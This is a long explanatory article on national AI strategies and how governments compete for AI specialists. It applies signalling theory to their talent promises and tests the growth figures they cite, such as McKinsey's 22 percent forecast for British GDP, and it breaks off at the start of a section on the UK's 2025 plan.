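# National AI strategies, competition for AI specialists, and brain drain from countries other than the United States and China

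## What national AI strategies are and why specialists matter to them

A national AI strategy is a document that sets out a government's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to achieve them. Canada's 2017 strategy is generally considered the first, and some 95 countries had one by the end of 2025. Typically, the government says it wants to lead the world or its region in some part of AI, and it offers AI specialists, the people who research, build or adapt AI systems, incentives such as university chairs, research fellowships or easier visas. Governments often make these offers because they worry about brain drain, the emigration of skilled people on a scale that leaves the home country worse off.

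### What counts as a strategy, and who writes it

National AI strategies have no official definition, so the number of them depends on the definition a researcher picks. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and counted any document that dealt only with AI and covered the whole country. They included documents with titles like "action plan" or "policy framework", but excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department. Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, an early survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, defined a strategy as a coordinated set of government policies for maximising the benefits of AI and minimising its costs. By that definition the United States had no strategy in 2018, although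 it was funding a great deal of AI research.

Counts of national AI strategies still depend heavily on the researcher's judgement. Faveri and Bhasin list Mexico and South Africa as having a strategy by the end of 2025, but the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists both as still drafting one. Comparing two totals therefore requires checking how each source defines a strategy.

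Countries also draft their strategies in different ways. Brazil's science ministry wrote the country's strategy. The British government commissioned an independent review from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the former IBM executive Jérôme Pesenti, and six months later included many of their 18 recommendations in its own plan. France based its 2018 strategy largely on a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. More than 11,000 people took part in a public consultation before Canada published a new strategy in June 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

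The contents are more uniform. As Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describe the usual layout, a diagnosis of the country's position comes first, with its strengths, gaps and infrastructure, and lists of actions by policy area follow. Dutton sorted the actions into eight areas:

- scientific research
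- development of AI talent
- skills and the future of work
- use of AI in industry
- ethical standards
- data and digital infrastructure
- AI in government
- inclusion and social well-being

Research or industry received the heaviest emphasis in 15 of the 18 strategies he examined. Inclusion and the future of work came last.

Nine of the 18 governments Dutton covered had attached funding and specific policies when they announced their strategies, in amounts from under US$25 million in Australia to nearly US$2 billion in South Korea. The other nine, including China, had issued guiding documents with no budget, though the Chinese government later announced a US$2 billion AI park. Targets are rarer than budgets. Pelissari and colleagues found that most strategies lack a roadmap for implementation or a way to track it, and that within the European Union only Finland, France and Hungary had set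 performance indicators. Argentina's 2019 plan, by contrast, contains more than 70 indicators.

### From Canada to 95 countries

The first national AI strategy, Canada's, grew out of a fear of losing specialists. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, describes a period before 2017 when companies were hiring students and professors away from Canada and "everybody [was] moving south". University administrators and business executives lobbied the federal government for AI funding. The March 2017 budget provided $125 million, which CIFAR was to administer, according to the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The reasoning, according to a summary in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was that Canadian ideas were in demand around the world, but the activity had to stay in Canada for the country to benefit.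 In the first phase, CIFAR therefore worked to attract, train and keep researchers, together with three institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Help for businesses that wanted to use AI came only in a second phase, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page.

China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) describes three waves. Technologically advanced countries came first, with plans about science and industrial competitiveness. From 2018 to 2020 governments added ethics, workforce training and public services, and since 2021 they have written more about risk management and implementation. However, Pelissari and colleagues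 describe missing roadmaps, so governments may well write more about implementation than they used to but still seldom specify who does what by when.

More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI, which lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica among the recent adopters. High-income countries are adding strategies more slowly and putting much of their effort into consolidating existing ones. Stanford HAI cautions that its data record what governments have published and should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

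The caveat applies to rich countries as much as to poor ones. The aims of Canada's 2026 strategy, "AI for All", include creating 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years, building a public supercomputer and raising AI adoption from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 (Xinhua, *Canada unveils national AI strategy*, 2026). On the day of the launch, Baxter's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) called it "light on timelines and details".

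### What the documents have in common

Two content analyses, several years apart, broadly show what governments put into national AI strategies. For the earlier one, researchers read 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021, marked every passage about what the government would do, and grouped the passages into thirteen functions of the state. Human capital, meaning measures to train and attract people, was the only function present in all 31. Ethics, research and development, and regulation each appeared in 24 documents (the researchers give this count out of 34, apparently because it includes three strategies they later set aside). Data, support for the private sector and use of AI in public services also appeared in more than half. Awareness-raising, digital infrastructure, national security, national challenges such as health care, international cooperation and direct financial support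 were less common.

The researchers then ran a topic model over the same texts. A topic model is an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into clusters called topics, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. It doesn't use the meanings of the words, so researchers have to choose the number of topics and name them. They chose three, because larger numbers were harder to interpret, and named them development, control and promotion. Control made up 39 percent of all the text, development 32 percent and promotion 28 percent.

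To classify a country, the researchers averaged its shares from the two methods. Lithuania, for example, got 40 percent for promotion from the hand-coding and 35 percent from the model, an average of 37.5 percent. Its average for control was 34.5 percent, so it went into the promotion group, along with Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Most of the control group are EU members, and the development group includes China, Japan, South Korea and Russia. With margins as thin as Lithuania's, the three groups are a rough guide at best. The finding about human capital is much more reliable. The researchers found new degree programmes and retraining for adults in almost all the strategies. Many also included research centres to attract specialists, posts shared by universities and companies, and schemes to recruit foreigners or bring the country's own emigrants home.

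Faveri and Bhasin worked on a larger scale, reading 74 national strategies (counting updated versions separately) and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They built a list of goals, approaches and principles from a first reading. On a second reading, they marked each item as present or absent in each strategy and copied out the passage that supported the decision.

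| Item in the strategy | Strategies out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Build national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Become an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Innovation as a goal | 49 | 66% |
| Build capacity through skills | 49 | 66% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Faveri and Bhasin list attracting AI businesses as a separate goal, and increasing the number of highly skilled workers and graduate students as one way to support research. They chart both by year but give no totals, so the closest firm figure for specialists is the 49 strategies in which governments aim to build capacity through skills.

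The table gives a strategy the same mark for one sentence as for a funded programme. Spain got its mark for increasing skilled workers partly because universities there had created new AI degrees. The sample also excludes documents that are not in English, including Argentina's and Chile's, so Latin America is underrepresented. Still, a striking 59 governments aim to lead in AI. Some aim to lead only their own region, as Kenya does in aspiring to be Africa's leading AI hub, but most of the 59 cannot succeed because only a few countries can lead at once.

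African governments follow the African Union's continental strategy closely on nearly everything, and one of the few things they add is attracting AI talent from abroad. Nordic and Baltic governments also add talent attraction to what their regional strategy contains. Faveri and Bhasin take the African additions as a sign that the more advanced countries are starting to go beyond the common template. A simpler reason may also apply, since neighbours can agree on ethics and data protection but are competing for the same specialists.

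### Why governments treat specialists as a national resource

Few people can build the most advanced AI systems, and the number of such systems each country produces gives a rough idea of how few places employ them. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Stanford HAI, using that list, reports that in 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30, South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. Companies made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, were involved in 42.

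These figures are the basis for distinguishing dominant from non-dominant countries. The United States and China are dominant because they lead in both AI models and the number of elite researchers. Every other country is non-dominant, including South Korea, Britain and Ghana. The term describes a country's weight in the field and is a poor guide to the quality of its people. Switzerland and Singapore, for example, have more AI researchers and developers per head than either the United States or China.

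The share of AI models built in the United States and China depends on which models are counted. The two countries accounted for roughly nine tenths of the notable models credited to countries in 2025, but they hold only about two thirds of Epoch AI's broader count, which includes smaller and less prominent models and accumulates them over the years. By 2025 that count had reached 1,618 models for the United States, 849 for China, 229 for Britain, 141 for France and 125 for Canada. Other countries can evidently build models, but building the leading ones is harder. Epoch AI credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works for an institution there, so a Canadian at a Californian company adds to the American total, which illustrates the problem brain drain poses for Canada's government.

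Unlike supercomputers, specialists can move abroad. A professor can resign to take a foreign job, and a company can hire several members of a laboratory at once. Specialists tend to gather where colleagues, computing power and money already are, so each departure makes a country a little less attractive to those who remain. A few good arrivals can start the opposite process, which is presumably why Canada concentrated its first funding in three institutes. Unlike exported oil, however, emigrants may return or work with former colleagues from abroad.

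Since about 2025, sovereign AI has become another prominent motive. It is a government's aim to control the computing power, data, models and skills its country depends on. Stanford HAI divides AI sovereignty into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent, the last being a nation's ability to develop and keep the people who build, deploy and govern AI systems. Most of the visible spending goes on infrastructure. Europe and Central Asia went from 3 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while Latin America and the Caribbean had 8 and South Asia had 2. Governments can fill some of that gap by inviting in foreign companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI, which have announced infrastructure projects in many countries, but a country without its own specialists will then depend on outsiders to run and adapt the machines. When launching Canada's new strategy, the Prime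 Minister of Canada (2026) warned that slow adoption of AI could drive talent and startups abroad and leave critical parts of the country's AI sector under foreign control. Canada had much the same fear at the time of its previous strategy, nine years earlier.

### Questions to put to a strategy

Publishing a strategy proves only that a government intends to act, so a reader has to check everything beyond that. The questions below build on one another, so it helps to take them in order.

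1. Whom is the government addressing, and what would it cost to go back on its word? A strategy is partly a signal, a statement meant to tell investors, voters or rival states something they cannot observe directly.
2. Where do the promised economic gains come from, and who calculated them?
3. What does the government expect to happen to jobs that AI could do, and has it budgeted for it?
4. How many specialists arrive and how many leave, and whom does the dataset count as a specialist?
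5. Why do the ones who leave go?
6. Does their going harm the country? Emigration alone does not prove brain drain.
7. Have the measures in the document kept, attracted or brought back specialists anywhere else?

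## Finding out what a strategy signals and to whom

Governments make promises in their national AI strategies that readers cannot check, for example that a new research institute will still have money in ten years. Economists have a theory of when readers should believe such promises. They developed it for job applicants, but it applies fairly well to governments, and it explains why an announced ambition to lead in AI tells readers so little.

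### Why a published ambition is weak evidence

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be but can see some of the applicant's characteristics. He distinguished indices, such as age, which an applicant cannot change, from signals, such as education, which an applicant can change with effort or money. His central condition is that a signal must be easier for productive applicants to acquire than for unproductive ones. If a degree took both groups the same effort, both would make the same choice about getting one, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

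Two governments trying to attract foreign AI researchers are in much the same position as two job applicants. Suppose one can afford to run a research institute for many years, the other cannot, and researchers cannot tell which is which. To adapt Spence's numbers, each government gains 2 if researchers believe it is able and 1 if they believe it is not, since a few will come anyway. Putting an amount y into the institute costs the able government y/2 and the unable one y, because the unable one has to borrow at high interest or take the money from schools. Researchers believe that any government that has put in at least 1.5 is able.

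| | Puts in nothing | Puts in 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Able government | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |
| Unable government | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

Only the able government does better by funding the institute than by staying out, so researchers who trust the funder are right. This holds only if the threshold is between 1 and 2. At 0.8, the unable government would also fund the institute, since it would get 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 instead of the 1 it gets by staying out. At 2.4, even the able government would stay out, since funding would give it only 2 − 1.2 = 0.8.

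If the signal is a document announcing that the country will become a leader in AI, rather than an institute, it costs able and unable governments the same, say 0.01, so both publish it. Researchers who move because of it find out that half of the governments cannot deliver, and from then on they treat every government with a strategy as average, worth 1.5. Publishing is still worthwhile, because researchers may assume that a government without a strategy is an unable one. This may partly explain why so many governments announce that they aim to lead. A more lavish launch does not help researchers tell the governments apart. If it costs each government 0.3, both still go ahead, and researchers can learn something only when the cost differs between able and unable governments.

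Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives researchers the same information, so a higher one within that range only wastes the able government's money. This is a risk when governments bid against one another for the same people. Even at a threshold of 1.5, the able government ends up with 1.25, less than the 1.5 it would get if nobody could tell the two governments apart.

Spence deliberately left reputation out of the model because he assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to become known for honesty. Governments, however, publish one strategy after another, so the easiest test is often to look up what happened to the promises in the last one.

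### Who reads a strategy

Most governments write for several audiences at once. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) analysed 22 strategies, totalling 1,068 pages, from 21 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The strategies date from September 2017 to February 2020. One of the three researchers also sat for six months on three committees that were drafting national strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had worked on several such strategies. The interviewees said the texts were meant for ministries, companies, civil society and the general public, and that officials then turned them into videos, dossiers and press briefings.

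Foreign researchers are the audience that matters most for brain drain. *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2021) lists attracting foreign AI experts among the reasons for publishing a plan, along with finding research partners and building regional data networks. Of the 22 European documents, only those of Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia had no English version when Bucher and colleagues collected them. An English version suggests that a government had foreign readers in mind, but it is weak evidence because translation costs little.

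Those readers also see passages the government wrote for people at home. Iceland's strategy aims to prevent "an exodus of people with specialised education". Belgium's says the country lacks "both the capacity and tools" for the AI transition, and Spain's calls the country's technological investment so far insufficient. Such admissions help justify new spending to voters and finance ministries, but a researcher comparing job offers may take them as a reason to go elsewhere.

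One of the advisers told Bucher and colleagues that private companies and technology firms are usually the first to react to a strategy. Investors look for the sectors that will get state support, and some governments specify who will get it. Germany's strategy, for instance, promises targeted help to the Mittelstand, the country's small and medium-sized companies. Forecasts of economic growth, some of them inflated, are also aimed largely at investors.

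Other governments read the same document with different concerns. Allies may look for shared values and offers to pool data or research, while rivals may look for military intentions. Few strategies include national security as a goal, but governments differ sharply on military uses of AI. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, a summary of the 2021 study published by the American think tank Brookings, notes that some governments mention using AI for weapons while others condemn AI-enabled war.

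A government cannot fully control how rivals interpret its plans, or even which actions they attribute to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, cites evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Recruitment can also irritate allies. France's "Safe Place for Science" campaign, for which Diplomatic Courier's *Advanced AI expert migration* gives a figure of €15 million, is aimed at American scientists, but US officials can see it too.

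When addressing voters, governments tend to mix fear with hope. Belgium's strategy says that AI could "set us free" and, a little later, that the country risks falling behind. Bucher and colleagues checked their own reading with software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but nearly every document had some negative ones. These came early in Iceland's strategy, throughout Belgium's and late in Germany's. The researchers did not study how readers reacted to the wording. One adviser described another motive, which was to calm media "hysteria" about AI.

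The government's own ministries are the least visible audience. "We somehow address all those politically responsible", one adviser said. Officials in education, transport or justice learn from the strategy which priorities their own plans should follow.

### Judging intent and truthfulness in 34 plans

The 2021 study by Fatima and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to work out what governments signal through their plans. It covers the 34 national plans in existence in January 2020. The researchers asked two questions about each kind of statement, whether the government meant to send the message (intentionality) and whether conditions in the country back it up (veracity). The answers give four types of signal:

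- Traditional signals are deliberate and true, such as an accurate figure for research spending.
- Inadvertent disclosures are true, but the government did not mean to reveal them. A plan for very heavy spending on infrastructure, for example, suggests that officials think the existing infrastructure is poor.
- Opportunistic signals are deliberate and false.
- Mixed signals are false without any clear intention to mislead.

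The team reused their earlier coding of the plans' content, which gave a plan a 1 for each of 37 items it mentioned and a 0 for each it left out. They grouped the items into themes and kept five as outcomes: AI research, data for AI, algorithmic ethics, AI governance, and the use of AI in public services. For the conditions, they collected 53 indicators, mostly from the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index for 2017–18, and reduced them to five broad measures: democracy, effective government, reform orientation, political participation, and technical environment.

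They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which finds combinations of conditions that tend to occur together with an outcome. Each country gets a score between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to a group. For instance, a country with at least 8 out of 10 on a democracy index counts as fully democratic. The results include coverage, the share of the outcome that the combinations account for.

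Democracies gave ethics and governance more attention in their plans than authoritarian states did. Russia and the United Arab Emirates were low on ethics, and the Emirates were also low on governance. Among the democracies, those with a weaker technical environment stood out for this emphasis, including New Zealand, India, Lithuania, Spain, Serbia, the Czech Republic, Mexico, Italy and Uruguay. Fatima and colleagues suggest that these governments want to protect themselves against foreign AI systems and set rules before an industry develops.

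Spence's condition suggests a less flattering explanation. Strict rules are easy to adopt in a country with few AI companies to object to them, so a promise of ethical AI from such a government is weaker evidence of commitment than the same promise from one with a large industry. The pattern is also loose, since the combinations the researchers found cover only 43 percent of the emphasis on ethics, compared with 78 percent for governance.

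The researchers concluded that governments lack the means to deliver the public services they promise. National plans contain a great deal about AI for citizens, but the team found no combination of conditions that went with a strong score on public services. They think public agencies work too rigidly for AI-enabled services. In authoritarian states, they suspect that the real purpose is to control citizens.

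Their final matrix is below, next to the version in their Brookings summary.

| Outcome | Fatima and colleagues | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | deliberate, high veracity | same |
| Data for AI | deliberate, high veracity | same |
| Algorithmic ethics | inadvertent, high veracity | same |
| AI governance | inadvertent, high veracity | same |
| Public services, democracies | inadvertent, low veracity | deliberate, low veracity |
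| Public services, authoritarian states | deliberate, low veracity | inadvertent, low veracity |

The last two rows are a serious problem for the method. The same researchers, using the same data, accused authoritarian governments of deliberate misdirection in one publication and democratic governments in the other. Within the journal article, they first call the democracies' signals on public services mixed and then call them probably opportunistic. The rules for ethics and governance also changed. In the article, a signal is inadvertent if it appears in the plans without support from the country's conditions, whereas in the summary it is inadvertent if it appears in the conditions but not in the plans. The team did not ask the officials what they meant, so "intention" here refers to a pattern in coded text.

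The veracity ratings also have weaknesses. The team found no combination of conditions that set countries apart on research, took this to mean that all 34 are strong in it, and gave research the best rating. But the lack of a pattern is equally consistent with every government promising research whether or not it can pay for it. The outcomes come only from the text of the plans, so the study cannot show which governments have deployed AI in public services. Most of the conditions are general, such as trust in politicians or judicial independence. None of the five measures includes research funding for AI, computing power or the number of AI specialists, which a reader would most want to compare with a promise about talent.

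Intent may matter less than the matrix implies. Spence pointed out that employers learn from a degree even if the person who earned it was not thinking of it as a signal. Researchers can likewise learn something from a well-funded institute even if a government built it purely for the science.

### Comparing ambitions with resources

A reader can also ignore intent and check only whether a country has what its plan requires. Economists call this screening, in which the less informed side sets a test instead of waiting for a signal. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Interpreting national artificial intelligence plans* to separate plans that merely reflect national pride from those that governments are carrying out.

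Brookings' *Winners and losers in the fulfillment of national artificial intelligence aspirations* describes the method and was published when 44 countries had an AI plan. The team collected data on supercomputers, public and private spending on AI, AI startups, patents and conference papers, and people with degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They expected five separate dimensions, but a factor analysis, which groups indicators that rise and fall together, produced only two, people and technology.

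Countries high on both people and technology are "Leaders", and those high on only one are "People Prepared" or "Technically Prepared". "Aspirational" countries are low on both, meaning their governments have published a plan but not yet made much progress towards it. China was strong on both. India was slightly ahead of everyone on people but well behind on technology. South Korea, Germany and Britain were just outside the top positions.

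The people dimension is the relevant one for judging a talent promise. Brookings' *The people dilemma* splits it into a current job market, measured by AI skills and hiring on LinkedIn, and a future one, measured by STEM graduates. India was at the 94th percentile on the current market and the 92nd on the future one, Singapore at the 82nd and 94th, Germany at the 73rd and 98th, and Canada at the 80th and 38th.

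This is a better check than the 2021 matrix because it uses facts from outside the plan, but its results need careful reading. Sweden is at the 48th percentile for the current market and the 72nd for the future one. It appears in the group with a strong present and a weak future, although its figures suggest the opposite. China, also at the 48th percentile for the current market, is in the group with a weak present and a strong future. As Brookings describes them, several technology indicators, such as the numbers of supercomputers and startups, are totals, which puts small countries at a disadvantage. The newsletter article *The global landscape of AI power* reports that a later Brookings ranking put Singapore and Austria in the bottom group with Mexico and Uganda. Countries in that group lack competitive investment, technology or both, and the use of totals may explain why Singapore and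 Austria are there.

Migration is a bigger gap. Graduates who emigrate immediately still count towards their home country's future market. The researchers knew this, and wondered how many Chinese and South Korean graduates would leave. They also ranked the United States 15th on people, behind Portugal, and warned that it could soon drop to the second tier without far more STEM graduates. Yet the United States produces more notable AI models than any other country. A country's own graduates are evidently a poor guide to who works there.

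Such indicators also go out of date within a few years. The 2021 study judged plans from as late as 2019 largely against an index for 2017–18, and any count of supercomputers from the time of the 2022 study is now of little use because governments have built so many since. A reader who wants to screen a strategy today can use the same approach but would need current data.

### Four kinds of cost behind a talent promise

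Spence's condition is easier to apply when one knows what forms a cost can take. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal for AI. It takes them from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether later conduct affects that cost. CSET's examples are mostly about the safety and military use of AI, but the four kinds also apply to promises about talent.

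| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example of a talent promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on an institute |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Permanent posts, multi-year fellowships |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public target with a date, or a right to a visa written into law |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping the promise | A laboratory that pays for itself only if specialists come to use it |

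A budget that parliament has passed is a much stronger signal than a figure in a minister's speech, but it is not yet a sunk cost. Quek makes the same distinction for military bases. When the United States announces a base abroad, it only commits itself to a future cost, which is sunk once the base is built. A talent budget likewise becomes a sunk cost as officials spend it, and a future government may decide not to fund the programme's later years.

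The size of the sum matters as well. Diplomatic Courier reports that Britain was preparing a £50 million scheme to attract international researchers. If one researcher with a small team costs £1 million over five years, which is only a guess for illustration, the scheme pays for about fifty. Quek tested the four kinds of signal in experiments. Participants found signals based on sunk costs, instalments or tied hands more credible than free ones only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were small. Quek studied signals between states, and a researcher choosing a job may be easier to persuade than a rival government. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a token fund changes many minds.

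Visas are a different case because announcing a new one costs almost nothing. The government mainly risks losing support over time if voters dislike immigration. Almost any government can offer visas to AI specialists, but it can only issue them if specialists apply, so the number issued depends as much on what specialists think of the country as on the government's resolve.

Filled posts are probably the best evidence, because the government has to pay the salaries and a specialist who has looked closely at the offer has to accept it. An unreliable institute will find it hard to fill its posts at any reasonable salary. But it matters where the new people came from, because an institute can fill its posts by hiring from a nearby university.

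Strategies often use tied-hands signals, usually targets, because they are easy to make. These signals work only if somebody will punish the government for missing the target. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries. Foreign researchers are in a similar position to those adversaries, since they can't vote in the country that made the promise. A target also doesn't tie a government's hands if nobody measures progress toward it, and most strategies lack a way to do so.

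All four kinds face what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The standard models assume that a sender's character is fixed, but governments lose elections and ministers change their minds, so a signal that was honest when the government sent it can still mislead. This matters to a researcher deciding whether to move a family for ten years. A permanent contract, or money already given to an independent body, is a better safeguard than next year's budget line because a new minister cannot easily take either one back.

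A given sum also signals different things from different governments. France can obviously afford €15 million, so American scientists can learn something from the campaign about the French government's intentions but nothing about its means. The same sum from a poor country would be evidence of both.

### Other reasons to publish a strategy

Signalling to outsiders is only one reason to write a strategy, and for many governments it may not be the main one. Coordination inside government has the best direct evidence, because it comes from people who took part. One adviser told Bucher and colleagues that the drafters had set "very generic goals" in order to create "something like a political mandate for action". Ministries could then point to the strategy when they proposed rules or spending in their own fields. This would explain why so many strategies are vague, since a mandate that has to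 cover schools, courts and energy cannot go into much detail. The evidence is thin, though, since it rests on three interviews and one person's observations in European committees, which the researchers used mainly to check their reading of the texts.

Governments may also be imitating one another. In December 2018 the European Commission presented a coordinated plan under which every EU member state was to have a strategy by mid-2019. Many missed the deadline, but it gave governments a reason to publish even if they had nothing to announce. Bucher and colleagues found the same storylines of pride, threat and promise across the 22 documents. They cite earlier research suggesting that standard wording protects officials from blame, because those who follow the norm are harder to criticise when something goes wrong. Their own committee observations fit that explanation.

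Brookings' *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (March 2026) adds a way to test for imitation. Countries have different strengths in AI, which tend to follow their existing industries. India leans towards education and financial technology, for example, while Germany, Japan and South Korea concentrate on areas such as manufacturing and robotics. Governments that plan around their strengths should therefore produce rather different plans. Faveri and Bhasin's counts show that the broad aims are nearly identical, but Fatima and colleagues, who had expected the 34 plans to be alike, found considerable variation in the detail. So imitation seems to explain the plans' broad aims better than their details.

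Donors and consultants may also have shaped some strategies, especially in countries with few officials to spare, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. Fatima and colleagues assumed that each plan represents its government's intentions and acknowledged that they could not check how governments had drafted the plans. The committees that Bucher and colleagues observed were in Europe, where foreign aid donors are less likely to be involved. A reader has to investigate each strategy separately, starting with its acknowledgements, public records of government contracts and any passages that also appear in another country's strategy. A strategy that a donor paid for is a weaker signal, because the government has spent hardly anything on it and may lose interest when the grant ends.

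Much of the evidence is against the last possibility, that a strategy is simply a plan. A Brookings report found that most governments had left delivery plans, responsibilities and timelines out of their strategies, according to the Global Government Forum's *National AI strategies more “aspirational than practical”, report finds* (2020). Van Noordt and colleagues (2023) studied the parts of strategies on the use of AI in government and found few initiatives to improve funding or the administration's own capacity.

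A strategy that lacks detail may still be a serious plan, because the ministry may write its delivery plan later or keep it internal. Officials' actions over the next year or two are better evidence. If they meant to carry out the strategy, the next budget will contain money for the promised chairs and fellowships, and an official will be able to say how many are filled.

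## Checking the economic gains a strategy promises

Governments often support a national AI strategy with a figure for how much larger the economy will become, usually as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In the British and Indian cases below, officials took the figure from a consultancy, a company's commissioned research or an international organisation, but did not include all of its conditions. A reader can usually find the missing ones in an hour or two.

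### Six questions about a growth figure

1. Who first calculated it? The footnote may lead to a second document that cites a third. The original should give the base year, without which a percentage means little.
2. Is it gross or net? A gross figure counts only what AI adds. A net figure subtracts the cost of the transition and the output that other firms lose.
3. Is it the top of a range? "Up to" and "as much as" are the usual signs.
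4. How quickly do firms have to adopt AI for the figure to come true?
5. How much of the gain depends on the strategy, and how much would arrive anyway?
6. Who paid for the estimate, and do they sell AI or advice about it?

Turning the total into a yearly rate also helps, because people have a sense of normal growth. A rise of 22 percent over eleven years, for example, is 1.22 to the power of 1/11, minus 1, or about 1.8 percent a year.

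### The 22 percent of 2021

When the British government published its first AI strategy in September 2021, an article from the IET (2021), a professional body for engineers, presented a McKinsey study as support for the government's view. In that study, AI raised British GDP by 22 percent by 2030. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) contains no forecast of British GDP and no reference to McKinsey, though a reader of the article could easily have taken the 22 percent for an official forecast. The strategy's only GDP figure, in a passage about climate change, is a 4.4 percent gain for the whole world, from a study by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC. The UK government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, has no forecast either.

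The closest thing to an official figure came from the AI Council (2021), the expert committee that called for a strategy that January. Its advice opened with PwC's 2017 estimate of a 10 percent rise in GDP by 2030. Over thirteen years, that is about 0.7 percent a year, well under half of McKinsey's rate.

The 22 percent figure comes from McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom* (2019), a briefing note for London Tech Week. The gain is measured against "current GDP", which in June 2019 meant roughly that year's. Elsewhere the analysts count twelve years to 2030, so they may have started from 2018, which would lower the yearly rate from 1.8 to 1.7 percent. Either way, the gain is in addition to whatever growth Britain would have had without AI.

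Britain's whole economy has not grown by 1.8 percent a year in recent years, leaving aside the pandemic slump and rebound. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2024) estimated growth of 0.1 percent for 2023 and projected 0.7 percent for 2024. The IMF's *United Kingdom* (2025), a staff statement from May of that year, projected 1.2 percent for 2025 and 1.4 percent for 2026. Statisticians have since revised some of these figures by a few tenths of a point, not enough to close the gap. If AI had been adding 1.8 percent a year, the rest of the economy would have had to shrink by nearly 1 percent a year.

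McKinsey's analysts warned that the gains would come late and might not be visible within five years. But if none had arrived by 2024, the whole 22 percent would have to come in the six years to 2030, at 3.4 percent a year. IMF staff put Britain's medium-term potential growth from all sources at 1.4 percent a year. AI in 2026 is far more capable than anything McKinsey modelled in 2019, so nobody can rule out a late surge. That surge would come largely from generative AI, though, which was not among the five technologies in the simulation, so it would be weak evidence that the method was sound.

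McKinsey does well on the second question because its 22 percent is a net figure. The gross gain is 36 percent, after deducting 19 points for sales that firms using AI take from competitors. The analysts then subtracted 7 points for transition costs and 7 for wider harms to the economy. They also labelled the numbers a simulation, meant to give a sense of direction "rather than forecasts", but the figure was repeated without that label.

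McKinsey's assumption about AI adoption has held up better than its growth forecast. The firm assumed that about 70 percent of companies would use at least one type of AI by 2030, and that fewer than half of large companies would use the full range. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IMF staff, cites business surveys that put British adoption at 34 percent in mid-2025, almost double the rate two years earlier and close to the American and European rates. The trade association techUK gives a lower figure of 25 percent. Surveys differ in whom they ask and how they phrase the question, and most count a firm with one chatbot subscription as an adopter. So adoption could reach the level McKinsey assumed even if its output forecast turns out to be badly wrong.

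Most of the 22 percent does not depend on a British strategy. McKinsey's estimate for the whole world was 16 percent, so at most 6 points come from Britain being better prepared than average. For the European Union, which then included Britain, McKinsey estimated a gain of €2.7 trillion with its existing capabilities and €3.6 trillion if it caught up with the United States. A policy that closed the entire gap would therefore account for only a quarter of the €3.6 trillion.

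The note names no outside client that paid for it. McKinsey wrote it with QuantumBlack, a company it owns that sells AI services to businesses, and much of the text advises companies on how to adopt AI quickly. McKinsey had no commercial reason to prefer a small number, though this doesn't make the number wrong.

### The £47 billion and the £400 billion of 2025

In January 2025 the UK government published a new AI plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had written at the science minister's request, and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Two growth figures from different sources appeared that day, but only one is in the plan.

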